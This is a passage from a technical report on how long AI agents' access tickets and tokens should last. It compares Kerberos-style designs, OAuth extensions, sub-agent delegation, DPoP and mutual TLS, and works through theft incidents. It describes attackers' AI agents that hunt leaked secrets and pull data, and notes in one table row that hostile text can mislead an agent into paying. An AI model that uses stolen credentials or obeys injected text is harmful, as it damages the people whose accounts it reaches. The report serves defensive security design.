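The website then uses the trust group and the relative validity to decide what data the agent may see and when to log it out. It also checks each request against the permissions the user set for that agent.

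The nonce prevents replay in the same way as Needham and Schroeder's message 4, so the login check does not need synchronised clocks, although checking the end times still requires a clock. The nonce is checked only at login. After that, the website has to recognise the agent by some other means, such as a browser cookie, and a thief who copied that could presumably continue until the session ended.

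Unlike a Kerberos file server, the website has to contact the issuer at each login. The agent carries a key and a number instead of a sealed ticket, and Auth keeps the end time in its database. This requires an extra exchange of messages, but lets the issuer refuse the login.

Step 4 may have a gap. As Kim and Kim describe it, Auth checks the agent's group but not whether it is the specific agent the user intended. Another agent in the same group that saw the number first could apparently collect the key. The rightful agent's request would then be refused, which would at least reveal that something had gone wrong.

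### How long would a stolen session key last?

The answer depends on what happens when the relative validity runs out. Suppose Auth creates a low-trust key at 09:00 with an absolute deadline of 15:00 and a relative validity of five minutes, and the agent first logs in at 11:00. If the key itself stops working after its relative validity, it expires at 11:05, since that comes before the absolute deadline, and a thief who copies it at 11:02 has three minutes to use it. A thief who copied it at 10:00, before the agent had used it, could start the five minutes at any time before 15:00.

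But Kim and Kim also describe relative validity as the time an agent may operate before it has to authenticate again. Auth will not issue the key twice, so it seems the agent authenticates again with the key it already has. A thief with a copy could do the same until 15:00. On that reading, the five minutes are the length of a session, and the exposure window can last up to six hours. The two limits would then work like a Kerberos ticket's endtime and renew-till, with the session key as the renewal credential.

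Kim and Kim's settings also give the longest lifetimes to the keys that can do the most. In the demonstration, a highly trusted agent could read the user's address, phone number and card details and make a mock purchase. Galluzzo and Regenscheid instead recommend shorter lifetimes for riskier resources. Kim and Kim's choice makes sense if the main worry is that the agent will misbehave, since a trusted agent is less likely to, but it makes less sense if the worry is a stolen key, because the agent's trustworthiness has no bearing on what a thief will do.

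### What the evaluation tested

Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition and trust level, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the agent's model. The issuer, the website and the agent all ran on one university supercomputer.

- Every login with the right session key succeeded, and every login with a wrong one failed.
- A low-trust agent could read the user's email address, as the user had allowed, but not the phone number.
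- Auth refused every agent from outside the entitled groups, and every repeated request for a key.
- The website ended every session when the relative validity ran out.

Five out of five is enough to show that these checks work as written, because they are fixed checks in ordinary software, though it would be weak evidence about a model's behaviour. A more important limit is that every test used a missing, wrong or expired credential, and none gave a copy of the right key to the wrong party, as happens in a theft. Kim and Kim also did not test a second login after the relative limit, a wrong clock or an early cancellation. They tested only one website and leave a formal proof of the design to future work. A bank that joined such a system would have to register with the issuer of every household or firm whose agents it wanted to serve.

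The agent was slow in Kim and Kim's tests. An average run took 127 seconds for high-trust agents, 140 for medium and 138 for low, measured from the agent's start until it had the permitted data from the website. Kim and Kim attribute the differences to the model's thinking time, not to the trust levels. Runs that Auth refused took 99 seconds, so perhaps 40 seconds of a successful low-trust run came after the key request. At that pace, an agent could complete only a handful of steps in a five-minute session.

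Network delays would add little time. By Kim and Kim's formula, a real deployment adds four delays between agent and issuer, four between website and issuer, and two between agent and website, where each data item adds one more. With three data items and 50 milliseconds per delay, the total is 0.65 seconds.

### What the token proposals prescribe

Most other proposals extend OAuth instead of replacing it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that tells a service who a user is. It keeps the user's identity token and adds two more, one that identifies the agent and a *delegation token* that links the agent to the user and states what the agent may do. The delegation token can carry an expiry time, but whoever sets up the delegation decides how long the token lasts.

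Sweeney recommends that an agent's token last 15 minutes and forbids lifetimes of more than an hour. The signed message that identifies the agent to the issuer may be valid for at most five minutes. To use the token, the agent must also prove that it holds a key it generated itself, normally a new one for each session.

In Sweeney's design, the bookkeeper deposits the bank's tokens with a *delegation server*, which stores them and gives the agent a separate token. To make a payment, the agent sends this token and the order to the delegation server. The server checks them, calls the bank with the stored credential, and returns only the bank's answer, so the agent never receives the bank's tokens. The bank can continue to use ordinary OAuth and needs no special support for agents.

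This takes the three refresh tokens off the agent's machine and lets one server apply the same lifetime to all three services, much as a Kerberos administrator would. A token can also limit the number of calls, to ten in Sweeney's example, which partly provides the cap on operations that South wanted in addition to a time limit.

A compromised agent still holds its token and the matching key, though, so Sweeney goes too far in writing that it has nothing for a thief to take. A thief who copies both can send orders to the delegation server until the token expires, and Sweeney himself justifies the 15-minute lifetime as a limit on the damage from a compromised token. The delegation server is also a very attractive target, since it stores long-lived credentials for every user and every connected service.

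*Transaction tokens* are used after the agent's order reaches the bank, where it may pass through a fraud check, a ledger and a payments system. If each of these forwards the agent's access token, a thief could copy it from any of them. The bank can instead exchange the access token on arrival for an internal token that describes this one payment. The general design, from the IETF's OAuth working group, calls for a short lifetime, no longer than the chain of calls, and leaves the exact figure to the deployer. A separate draft, *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, adds a record of which agent is acting. As Sweeney notes, such tokens carry information within one organisation about an authorisation that already exists, so they do not replace the ticket that the agent brings to the bank.

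NIST has given principles for credential lifetimes but has not specified a number of minutes. In its August 2026 post, NIST observed that many agents exist only briefly and argued that their credentials should be correspondingly short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only at the intended service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires agencies to have a documented token policy, which should cover lifetimes. NIST (2026) announced the final version of that guide on 15 September.

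NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The law firm adds that the project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The bank may consider a small firm's invoice agent to be one of these.

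| Proposal | Lifetime | Left to the deployer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 5 minutes to 2 hours from first access, within 6 hours to 1 day | Which agents to trust, and the settings themselves | Published in April 2026, with open-source code |
| South and colleagues | No figure | The expiry of each delegation | Research paper from January 2025 |
| Sweeney | 15 minutes recommended, 1 hour at most | How long the user's consent lasts | First version, July 2026; lapses on 29 January 2027 unless renewed |
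| *Transaction Tokens for Agents* | Short, with no figure | The number of seconds or minutes | Individual draft, still listed as current in July 2026 |
| NIST | As short-lived as the agent | A documented policy on lifetimes | Token guide final in September 2026; agent project under way |

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. In September 2026 no working group was backing Sweeney's. However, the IETF's OAuth working group added agents that act for users to its charter in June 2026, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. The drafts differ on whether an agent should hold a long-lived credential at all. One, which had reached its fifth version by July, gives agents their own refresh tokens so that they can work while the user is offline. Sweeney's draft does not give agents refresh tokens in that situation.

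### When the agent hires another agent

An agent often splits a job and gives part of it to a *sub-agent*, a second agent that works for the first. The usual rule is that the sub-agent's ticket may not outlive its parent's or allow anything that its parent's does not. If the issuer creates the sub-agent's ticket at time *t*, its end should be the earliest of:

- the time the sub-agent requested
- *t* plus the longest lifetime the issuer allows
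- the end of the parent's ticket.

Suppose the invoice agent renews its bank ticket at 09:10. The new ticket lasts until 09:20 and allows payments to any approved supplier, up to 5,000 euros in total. At 09:14 the agent starts a sub-agent to pay a stationer's invoice for 240 euros. The sub-agent requests a ten-minute ticket, which would last until 09:24, but the issuer shortens it to end at 09:20.

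| | Agent's bank ticket | Sub-agent's bank ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 09:10 to 09:20 | 09:14 to 09:20 |
| Who can receive money | Any approved supplier | The stationer |
| Limit | 5,000 euros in total | One payment of 240 euros |
| What a thief can do with a copy made at 09:16 | Spend what is left of the 5,000 euros, for four minutes | Pay the stationer 240 euros, if the sub-agent has not yet done so |

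Without the rule, token exchange could become an unintended way to renew tickets. The sub-agent's ticket would last until 09:24. At 09:23, whoever held it could exchange it for another that lasted until 09:33, and could keep doing this past 17:00 without a refresh token. The rule makes every ticket that descends from the agent's 09:10 ticket expire by 09:20, however many exchanges a thief makes.

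A slow sub-agent's ticket may expire before it finishes its task. If the stationer's invoice takes eight minutes to check, for example, the sub-agent can no longer pay it. The agent can avoid this by renewing its own ticket at 09:14 and delegating from the new one, which lasts until 09:24. It can also give the sub-agent a fresh ticket at 09:20. Either way, the agent keeps the renewal credential. At 16:55 neither method helps, because the grant ends at 17:00 and no ticket under it should last longer.

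Kerberos applies the rule to lifetimes automatically, but it limits a service ticket by the expiry of the ticket-granting ticket, which lasts for hours. An issuer for agents could likewise limit the sub-agent's ticket by the expiry of the grant. The sub-agent could then keep working after the agent's current ticket had expired, but not after 17:00. Keeping the exposure window short would require a separate maximum lifetime for sub-agents' tickets.

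Sweeney's design enforces the rule for scope, but less clearly for time. The delegation server must check that a sub-agent's permissions are a strict subset of its parent's, so an agent cannot pass on exactly the permissions it has. Permissions can include an end time, but the token has a separate one, and no rule requires the server to compare the child token's end time with the parent's. Suppose the agent's permission runs until 17:00 and its token until 09:20. At 09:14 the server could give the sub-agent a permission until 16:59 and a token with the recommended 15-minute lifetime. The permission passes the subset check, but the sub-agent's token ends at 09:29, nine minutes after its parent's.

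The subset check alone doesn't enforce limits on total quantity. If the agent may make ten payments and gives the sub-agent permission for nine, the check succeeds, but together they might make nineteen. To prevent this, the server has to subtract the sub-agent's payments from the agent's allowance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in the field.

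In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe an issuer they built that creates a narrower, short-lived ticket at each delegation and ties it to the receiving agent. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who controlled the sub-agent could carry out 1.5 of these actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the sub-agent received a copy of a broad bearer token. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.

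The comparison somewhat overstates the issuer's advantage, because a bearer token limited to the same task would also have kept the attacker to that task. The gain comes from the ticket's scope, not its lifetime, which this test did not vary. In separate tests the issuer rejected an expired ticket and an attempt to widen a ticket's scope through exchange, but Dantuluri and Sundi report no attempt to make a sub-agent's ticket outlive its parent's. The time needed to issue tickets is no reason to make them last longer, since an exchange took about 5.4 microseconds on a laptop, excluding network delay.

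Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, and found that none of them narrows a sub-agent's authority unless the developer adds a way to do so. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, provide for short-lived tokens that are each valid at one server, but they do not require a sub-agent's token to be narrower than its parent's.

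## How much can a thief do before the ticket expires?

A thief can use a copied ticket until it expires or someone cancels it. How much the thief can do before then depends on how old the ticket was when it was stolen and how fast the thief works.

### The odds for a single ticket

Let *T* be the ticket's lifetime, *a* its age at the moment of theft, and *d* the time from the theft until the service refuses the ticket because somebody has noticed and cancelled it. The exposure window is the smaller of two times:

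min(*T* − *a*, *d*)

For the bank ticket in the invoice example, *T* is 10 minutes and *a* is 4 minutes. The bookkeeper did not call the bank until 09:40, so *d* is at least 36 minutes. The thief therefore has 6 minutes, plus whatever leeway the bank allows for clock differences.

The issuer chooses *T*, but *a* depends on when the thief happens to strike. If thefts fall evenly over a ticket's lifetime, the average stolen ticket has *T*/2 left to run. Now suppose the thief needs *n* minutes to do the damage, and nobody cancels the ticket in that time. The thief succeeds only if the ticket was no older than *T* − *n* when copied. That part of the lifetime makes up (*T* − *n*)/*T* of the whole, so the chance of success is

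1 − *n*/*T* if *T* is greater than *n*, and otherwise 0.

For a thief who needs five minutes, this gives:

| Ticket lifetime | Average life left at the theft | Chance that the thief finishes | Average time left for further damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 92% | 25 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 0% | None |

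The last column is the average time left after the first job, (*T* − *n*)²/2*T*, counting a failed theft as zero. As the ticket's lifetime shortens, this average falls much faster than the thief's chance of finishing the first job. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to ten minutes roughly halves that chance but reduces the average time left to a twentieth.

In the invoice example, a thief who needs five minutes and copies the bank ticket at 09:04 finishes at 09:09, one minute before it expires. The same thief fails if he copies it after 09:05. He would succeed two times in three with the 15-minute tickets that Sweeney recommends for agents, and 99 times in 100 with Athena's eight-hour tickets.

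The zero in the table depends on how fast the thief works. A thief who needs four minutes will finish before a five-minute ticket expires one time in five, and one who needs 30 seconds will do so nine times in ten. The odds depend only on the ratio of *n* to *T*, so each time thieves double their speed, the issuer has to halve the ticket's lifetime to keep the odds the same.

The assumption that thefts are spread evenly over time fits a thief who breaks in at a random moment and takes the current ticket. A thief who finds an old log does worse. By 17:00, a log of every bank ticket the invoice agent has used contains 48 tickets, at most one of which still works.

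Malicious software on the agent's own machine has more time, because it can take each ticket the moment it arrives. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents contained code that stole cloud credentials when Python, the language the toolkit runs on, started up. With such a thief, it is safer to assume a window of the full *T* and more than one theft.

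Cancellation helps only if it comes before the ticket expires. Suppose the bank always cancels a stolen ticket 36 minutes after the theft. With ten-minute tickets, the average window is five minutes, just as it would be without cancellation. With one-hour tickets it is about 25 minutes instead of 30, and with one-day tickets just under 36 minutes instead of 12 hours. (When the delay before cancellation, *d*, is less than the ticket's lifetime, *T*, the average is *d* − *d*²/(2*T*).) So a firm that always canceled stolen tickets after 36 minutes would shorten the average window by only about ten minutes if it replaced one-day tickets with one-hour ones, while a firm that took a week to notice a theft would shorten it far more.

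### How fast attackers work

The five-minute figure in the table comes from a real attack. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework that lets AI agents run security-testing tools, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets belonging to other organisations' applications. In one case, an agent found such a secret and signed in as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, it began pulling data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service where companies store passwords and keys.

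Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that some of the agent's requests failed, and that the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article.

Five minutes could be too high or too low an estimate of *n*. The count began with the search, so a thief who already held the credential would have needed less time. But it ended when the agent started taking data, and the agent needed more time to finish.

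It is also a single case, and other attacks took longer. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* gives the same figure for some attacks by a group whose agents tried to sign in to Microsoft 365 systems at more than 2,250 organisations. If an attack needs most of three hours, a one-hour ticket will expire before the thief finishes unless the thief can renew it. Microsoft, however, has written that AI tools cut the time to exploit exposed credentials from hours to seconds, though it was promoting a product that detects exposed credentials.

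Shorter tickets alone would not have stopped the agent that reached the Key Vault, because it had found an application secret rather than stolen a ticket. An application uses this secret to prove its identity to the issuer and get new access tokens whenever it needs them, so the attackers' access depended on how long the secret remained valid. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October the attackers were signing in to various organisations with compromised credentials that nobody had yet cancelled.

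Such secrets often go on working for years:

- Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public code repositories. The 543,699 credentials in the title still worked in late July 2026. Half of them had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.
- Of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026).
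- GitGuardian also found 474 leaked GitHub App keys that still worked, some with administrator access, as Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports. A GitHub App uses its key to obtain short-lived tokens.

The 784 days overstate how long a typical leaked credential survives. Truffle Security's collection of code closed in August 2025, so everything in it had been public for at least eleven months when tested, and the count excludes credentials their owners had already cancelled. GitGuardian's 64% is the better guide because it comes from tracking one group of secrets over time. It suggests that for many leaked secrets *d* is measured in years, and that an end time on the secret itself would help a great deal.

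A ten-minute ticket published on GitHub by mistake would be useless to anyone who found it 15 minutes later. Expiry works very well against this kind of leak, provided the leaked credential is one that expires.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, the sales-software firm Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In 2025 thieves stole these tokens and used them for at least ten days.

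Salesloft traced the break-in to its GitHub account, which the intruders used between March and June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruders then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, that the thieves exported Salesforce customers' data from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

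The thieves had access to Salesforce data for about 12 days from the first known use of the stolen tokens. They may have had it for longer, since they must have taken the tokens before they used them. Salesloft did not say in its statement when the tokens were stolen, and CyberScoop noted at the time that the company was still withholding key details.

SC Media puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700. The internet company Cloudflare, which was one of them, speaks of hundreds.

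Larsen and colleagues do not give the ages of the stolen tokens. In a similar theft from the software company Gainsight later that year, some of the tokens were eight years old, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *salesloft token abuse shows why trust is the new attack surface*. Most people who approved a connection eight years ago have probably forgotten it.

The theft also put services other than Salesforce at risk. On 9 August the thieves used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens separately and announced this on 28 August, 19 days after the thieves had used them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thieves also held valid tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and that many companies were rushing to cancel them before anyone could use them. Ten-minute tickets would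 have expired before the companies heard of the theft, provided the thieves had not also stolen renewal credentials.

The theft at Cloudflare shows how long a thief may need in practice. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, the thieves spent days studying Cloudflare's support system, returned on 16 August to check how much data it held, and on 17 August exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare did not hear of the problem until 23 August.

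Under the formula, a thief who needs three minutes would finish before a ten-minute ticket expires 70% of the time. But these thieves also needed days to prepare, which a single ten-minute ticket would not have given them. The Key Vault case suggests that this protection is weakening, because an AI agent can now do some of the preparation in minutes.

Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts so a compromised session ends sooner. A timeout, like a short ticket lifetime, may do little against a thief who also holds a working refresh token.

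### Which credential the thief has

In the Key Vault and Drift cases, the attackers had something that outlasted any single ticket. What a ticket's end time is worth depends on which credential has leaked. In rough order of seriousness, a thief could copy:

| What the thief copies | What it gives access to | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| A service ticket and its session key | One service | The ticket's end time |
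| A renewal credential | Everything that this issuer's tickets cover under the grant | The end of the grant, if the issuer enforces it, or cancellation, after which the last ticket can run on for up to *T* |
| The agent's long-term secret | Everything that the issuer gives the agent in its own name | The secret's own end time, if it has one, or its replacement, after which the last ticket can run on for up to *T* |
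| The issuer's own key | Any account at any service that trusts the issuer | Services no longer trusting the key |

The formula describes the theft of a service ticket. If the ticket is a bearer token, the thief can use it without a session key.

If a thief steals an agent's renewal credential, a short ticket lifetime still helps, but it only limits how long the thief can continue after the issuer stops renewing. Suppose the thief copies the agent's renewal credential for the bank at 09:04, and the bank's issuer stops renewing at 09:40, when the bookkeeper calls. If the thief got a new ten-minute ticket at 09:39, it works until 09:49, so the theft lasts 45 minutes. The theft can last at most *d* + *T*, where *d* is the time from the theft until renewals stop and *T* is the ticket lifetime, or less if the grant ends first. With one-hour tickets, the thief could have continued until 10:39.

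**The agent's long-term secret** may be a password, a private key or an application secret like the one in the Key Vault case. A thief who has a Kerberos user's password can log in again each morning.

In OAuth, a thief needs only an application's secret to get a ticket if the application acts in its own name, as the one in the Key Vault case did. The invoice agent acts for the bookkeeper, so a thief would also need the refresh token to reach the bookkeeper's bank account. But companies often store the secret and the refresh token together.

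A ticket's end time does not protect against tickets forged with the issuer's stolen key, like those in the email theft that NIST describes. Only the key's own end time limits such a theft, and only if the services enforce it.

This order has exceptions. A thief can do more harm in six minutes with a bank ticket that allows payments of any size than in a year with a renewal credential for the firm's calendar. But an administrator can still use the order to see where an end time is most likely to be missing. Issuers routinely set one on tickets, but many long-term secrets have none, and those are the secrets attackers have been finding on GitHub.

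### When one act is enough

The main objection to relying on expiry is that a thief can do the worst damage in almost no time, and nobody can undo it. A payment order takes about a second. The theft of Cloudflare's support cases took a little over three minutes, and cancelling the credential afterwards could not bring them back. Deletion can be just as permanent. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports an 18-hour intrusion in which attackers used the identities of compromised applications to delete most of the storage accounts they targeted.

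The formula bears the objection out. For a thief who has one stolen ticket and no way to renew it, the chances of success are:

| Time the thief needs | One-day ticket | One-hour ticket | Ten-minute ticket | Five-minute ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours (the FBI's upper figure for privileged access) | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five minutes (the Key Vault case) | 99.7% | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| Three minutes (the Cloudflare export) | 99.8% | 95% | 70% | 40% |
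| One second (a payment) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Tickets would have to last barely more than a second to keep a thief who needs one second to act below a one-in-ten chance of success. The agent would then spend much of its time fetching new tickets. The objection is therefore correct for a single quick act, which no practical ticket lifetime will prevent.

A short lifetime does limit how many times the thief can use the ticket. Suppose the bank ticket allows payments of up to 1,000 euros each, and the thief's program makes one every ten seconds. The first payment costs the firm 1,000 euros whatever the lifetime. In the six minutes before the ticket expires, the thief can make 36 payments, worth 36,000 euros. With a credential that works until 17:00, the thief could make more than 2,800 payments, if the firm had enough money to cover them.

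A short lifetime also limits what a thief can save for later or sell. A stolen ten-minute ticket is useless to someone who buys it the next day. According to Larsen and colleagues, the Drift thieves mainly wanted to collect more credentials, and they searched the exported data for passwords and long-term Amazon cloud keys. A password that a customer had pasted into a support case in June might still have worked in August, but a ten-minute token would have expired.

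The firm can limit the first act only by restricting what the ticket allows. A ticket that can pay only the stationer, and only 240 euros, cannot send money to the thief. A spending limit is cruder but easier to set up. If the bank stops the agent at 5,000 euros in total, the thief in the example reaches that limit on the fifth payment, in under a minute, and after that the ticket's lifetime doesn't affect the loss.

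But the bank must count spending against the grant, not against each ticket. If every new ticket came with a fresh allowance of 5,000 euros, a thief with the renewal credential could use up to 48 tickets by 17:00 and take 240,000 euros. Shortening the ticket lifetime to five minutes would then nearly double the loss.

Narrow permissions don't prevent all harm. NHI Mgmt Group, which studies the credentials of software and machines, points out that a ticket that can change things may trigger an irreversible act even if it gives access to very little, and that a read-only ticket can do harm if it reaches sensitive data. The invoice agent has to read the firm's mail to find invoices, so a thief with its mail ticket can read the mail too. A cap on messages per hour would slow the thief down, but the thief might still read the most important message.

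The bank can also hold every payment to a new recipient for an hour. A payment that the thief sends at 09:05 is then still pending when the bookkeeper calls at 09:40, so the bank can cancel it. The thief cannot send the order again, because the ticket expired half an hour earlier. Data, however, cannot be recalled once it has been downloaded.

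## Does tying the ticket to a secret key stop a thief?

A thief can use a copied bearer token immediately, but needs the session key to use a copied Kerberos ticket. Many OAuth systems issue tokens that expire, as Kerberos tickets do, but do not tie them to a key, so a stolen ten-minute bearer token is easier to misuse than a stolen ten-minute Kerberos ticket.

Two OAuth standards restore the tie between a token and a secret key. The agent signs each request with the key under DPoP, or proves that it holds the key when it opens a connection under mutual TLS.

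### DPoP: a signature on each request

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies how to tie a token to a key pair. The agent keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The standard is meant as a second line of defence, because tokens have leaked through bugs outside OAuth, such as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let strangers read parts of web servers' memory.

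With DPoP, the invoice agent gets and uses its bank ticket as follows:

1. The agent generates a key pair.
2. It asks the bank's issuer for a ticket and attaches a *proof*, a short signed statement that includes the public key.
3. The issuer checks the signature and puts a *hash* of the public key in the ticket. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find other data that has the same one.
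4. For each payment, the agent sends the bank the ticket and a new proof.
5. The bank checks both before it pays.

The proof in step 4 contains:

- the type of request and the web address it goes to
- the time at which the agent made the proof
- a unique identifier, for example 96 random bits
- a hash of the ticket
- a nonce, if the bank has supplied one.

The bank checks the signature with the public key in the proof, then checks that this key matches the key hash in the ticket. Without the second check, a thief could generate another key pair and sign with that. The bank also confirms that the proof is recent and that the request type, the address and the ticket are the ones the agent signed for. The proof's hash of the ticket matters if the agent uses the same key to work for two firms. Without it, a thief could use a proof made for one firm's ticket with the other's.

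The signature does not cover the request body, which in a payment order would probably contain the amount and the recipient. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, to prevent changes in transit. But TLS does not protect logs kept at either end. A thief who finds a ticket and a very recent proof there could attach both to a different payment order, unless the bank recognises that the agent has already used the proof.

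### Identifiers and nonces

To limit replay, a service must refuse any proof more than a few seconds or minutes old. It can also record the identifiers it has seen and refuse repeats, much as a Kerberos service does with its replay cache.

Fett and colleagues make this list optional because a large service may run on many machines that share no memory. If the bank's machines keep separate lists, or none, a thief could send a captured proof to a machine that has no record of it.

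The list also can't stop a proof that nobody has used yet. The agent chooses the time that goes into a proof, so someone who controls the agent for a minute can sign proofs dated for later and take them away. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls.

The bank can require each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the bank issues. It answers the agent's first request with an error and a nonce, which the agent must include in a new proof. A thief cannot prepare proofs for a nonce that the bank has not yet issued. The first request needs an extra exchange of messages, but the bank can avoid this for later requests by sending the next nonce with each successful reply. It can also accept the same nonce several times, as long as it still refuses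 repeated identifiers.

If a service does not use nonces, the ticket's end time limits the damage. Each proof contains the hash of one ticket, so proofs that the thief prepares for the 09:00 bank ticket are useless after 09:10. With a stolen refresh token, the thief could also prepare a request for the next ticket, but not the proofs needed to use it, because that ticket does not exist yet. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services without nonces against long-lived tickets, even ones tied to a key.

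### Mutual TLS: a certificate on the connection

In an ordinary TLS connection, only the service proves its identity. It presents a *certificate*, a file containing its public key, and shows that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the agent does the same. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, use this to protect tickets:

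1. The agent connects to the issuer with its certificate. During the *handshake*, the exchange that opens the connection, it signs some of the data with its private key.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate in the ticket.
3. The agent connects to the bank with the same certificate and sends the ticket.
4. The bank compares the certificate on the connection with the hash in the ticket, and refuses the request if they differ.

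A thief who has the ticket and the certificate, which is not secret, still cannot complete the handshake without the private key. The signature is valid for only one connection, so the thief cannot replay it on another. TLS also protects the whole message in transit, including the amount and the recipient.

The bank does not need to know who issued the certificate, because it only checks that the same key holder has come back. A small firm's agent can therefore make its own certificate.

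Mutual TLS is harder to set up than DPoP in some ways. The bank has to ask for the certificate during the handshake, before it sees the ticket, so it has to know in advance which connections need a certificate. Many companies also end TLS connections at a separate machine in front of the application. That machine must pass the certificate details to the application securely, and Campbell and colleagues do not specify how. When the agent changes its certificate, its existing tickets stop working, so it has to fetch new ones.

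| | Kerberos | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the key | The issuer | The agent | The agent or its owner |
| Who else holds it | The issuer and the service | Nobody | Nobody |
| When the agent proves it has the key | When it presents a ticket | At every request | When it opens a connection |
| What limits replay | A clock check and a replay cache | A clock check, with optional identifiers and nonces | The proof works on only one connection |

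### Which thefts the key defeats

The software company WorkOS claims in the subtitle of its guide, *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), that tokens tied to a secret key "make token theft a non-event". That is roughly true if the thief gets only the token.

| What happens at 09:04 | Bearer ticket | Ticket tied to a key |
|---|---|---|
| A thief reads the ticket in a log or on the network | Works until 09:10 | Useless |
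| A thief copies the ticket and the private key | Works until 09:10 | Works until 09:10 |
| An intruder controls the agent's machine but cannot copy the key | The intruder can use each ticket anywhere until it expires | The intruder needs the machine to sign each proof |
| Hostile text misleads the agent | The agent pays | The agent pays |

A thief who takes a ticket from a log or the network cannot use it without the agent's secret key, even before the ticket expires. A short lifetime alone would let the thief use it until then. The key also protects against a dishonest service. If the accounts company received a ticket that the bank would also accept, it could not use that ticket at the bank without the key.

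This protection works only if the service checks the key. Fett and colleagues expect a service that does not support DPoP to accept a DPoP ticket as an ordinary bearer token. A service that accepts both kinds of token must refuse a DPoP ticket presented without its proof, or a thief could leave the proof out and still use the ticket.

The key can also protect the refresh token, which the application uses to renew its tickets. If an application has no credential of its own, a DPoP issuer must tie the refresh token to the application's key. A thief who copied the token from a log could not then use it to renew tickets. The issuer can do this even if the bank still accepts only bearer tickets, but in that case it should require nonces. Otherwise an intruder could prepare signed renewal requests in advance, and each would produce a bearer ticket that works without the key.

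If an application has its own secret, DPoP does not tie its refresh token to the key, because the application already has to identify itself when it renews. If a company stores the secret next to the refresh token, a thief who takes both can get new tickets tied to the thief's own key.

If the agent's private key is in an ordinary file, malicious software that searches the machine for credentials can take it along with the ticket. The thief can then sign new proofs and use the ticket from anywhere until it expires, as with a stolen Kerberos ticket and session key. Key-bound tokens would have helped in the Drift theft only if Drift had stored the keys where the intruders could not copy them.

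The agent can keep its key in a security module, a chip or protected program that signs data but never releases the key. An intruder who stays on the machine can't copy the key, but can have the module sign proofs for as long as the agent is online and use those proofs from another computer.

Suppose the firm removes the intruder at 10:00. A copied bearer refresh token would still work until 17:00. If the refresh token and the tickets were both tied to the module's key, the intruder could no longer get a usable ticket, but could still use proofs already prepared for the current ticket until that ticket expired or the bank changed its nonce.

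Fett and colleagues warn that an intruder might still get the issuer to tie new tickets to the intruder's own key, either by starting a new authorisation in the background or by altering the agent's software. The firm would then have to cancel the grant as well as clean up the machine.

### The agent that uses its own ticket

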